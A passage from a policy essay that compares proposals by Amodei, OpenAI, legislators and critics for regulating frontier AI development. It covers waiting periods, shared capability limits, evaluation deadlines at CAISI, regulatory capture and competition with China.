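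Applying a duty to everyone does not guarantee that everyone takes it seriously. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, supports the required risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks any developer could write one that satisfied the law without revealing much. He says Anthropic already has one framework written for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and another that it uses in practice.

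### OpenAI's shared limits

In its statement of the same day, OpenAI asks developers to work together on common standards. Under its plan, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability level. If the developers could not agree on what counted as adequate, they would all have to stay below that level. Like the chip proposal, the plan therefore has a strict fallback, although OpenAI does not present it that way.

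The first level would depend mainly on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It has also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, its preferred measure of capability, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Rivals could then see that OpenAI was approaching a level, but nobody is responsible for telling it to stop.

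NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman's post saying that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. He called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot. For a blocked change, the most important missing detail is how society would decide. If a legislature decided, OpenAI's plan would be close to Amodei's.

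The two companies may not disagree much. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. According to ARI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI may see shared standards as a starting point before a law exists.

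### A law has its own vetoes

A law also has veto players, because the House and Senate have to agree on it and the president has to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University said they will try to regulate AI and the Trump administration will veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

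In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) concedes that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change from an amusing toy into something extremely powerful. Congress could also be slow to amend a law. If a statute named the 500 prompts, replacing them would require the same majorities and presidential signature as passing the statute, which could be harder than getting six companies to agree.

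A statute could set the duty and let an agency choose the test, as Amodei would for the length of the waiting period. States could also act on their own. thezvi quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, so that states can go further in most areas. According to ARI, three states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks by August. If Congress were deadlocked, a state could still tighten the rules for developers that do business there, but those developers might then face several different tests.

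Delegating tests to an outside body creates a fallback problem, because the body may miss its deadline. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes 30 days and the deadline is 45 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes two evaluations in time and the other three models can be released untested. A developer could therefore avoid the test by submitting when CAISI is busy.

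If developers had to wait for the result instead, the fifth model would be held up for 90 days, and a government that disliked a company could delay that company just by working slowly. More staff would help under either rule. The institute also notes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

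The government might also misuse its power to block models. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer can at least try to bargain with a rival that vetoes a test, but it can do much less about an official who won't say what the problem is. Amodei would require the government to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This is better than the informal system ARI describes, because a company that knows the criteria can try to meet them or argue that it already has.

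### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argued that the November essay's single point of failure was the regulator. As Freedom Bunker relays his argument, Amodei spends pages on making AI behave well and none on the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the established companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Writing about Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that the company asking for a slower pace was currently winning the race.

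Supporters of regulation usually answer that it can exempt small companies. Lawfare reports that SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York limit their provisions to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but that startups dispute whether this spares them the burden. If Fir earned $450 million and its model matched Alder's, such a law would also restrain Alder while exempting Fir, the developer most likely to refuse.

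Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts said his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Neither developers nor a regulator they had influenced could loosen such a ban, but Congress would have to act again if safety research later justified an exception.

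Capture is a risk under any of these plans, but it is a weaker objection to a regulator than Le Pogam suggests, because the alternative is a standards authority that three of the leading companies are designing for themselves. Those companies could give themselves the authority's votes, while they would have to find a way to influence a regulator.

### One country's law

American law would not cover everything that foreign developers do in their own countries. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if the United States paused and China did not, the risk of AI harming humanity might not fall, because it would come from Chinese models instead.

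Amodei's waiting period is much milder than a pause, but it could still use up the American lead. In his November essay, he estimated that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose an American developer trains two much more capable models a year and waits 90 days before using each one for research. If it lost all that time and its Chinese rivals lost none, the lead would shrink by about six months a year and disappear within one or two years.

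That is the worst case. Older models could keep working on research during the wait, and people could prepare the next training run. Amodei would also try to slow Chinese developers by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights from theft. So whether his waiting period is acceptable depends largely on how well those controls work.

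LawAI describes a deal with China as the other main option. It would cover developers that American law can't reach, but either government could presumably veto changes to its terms.
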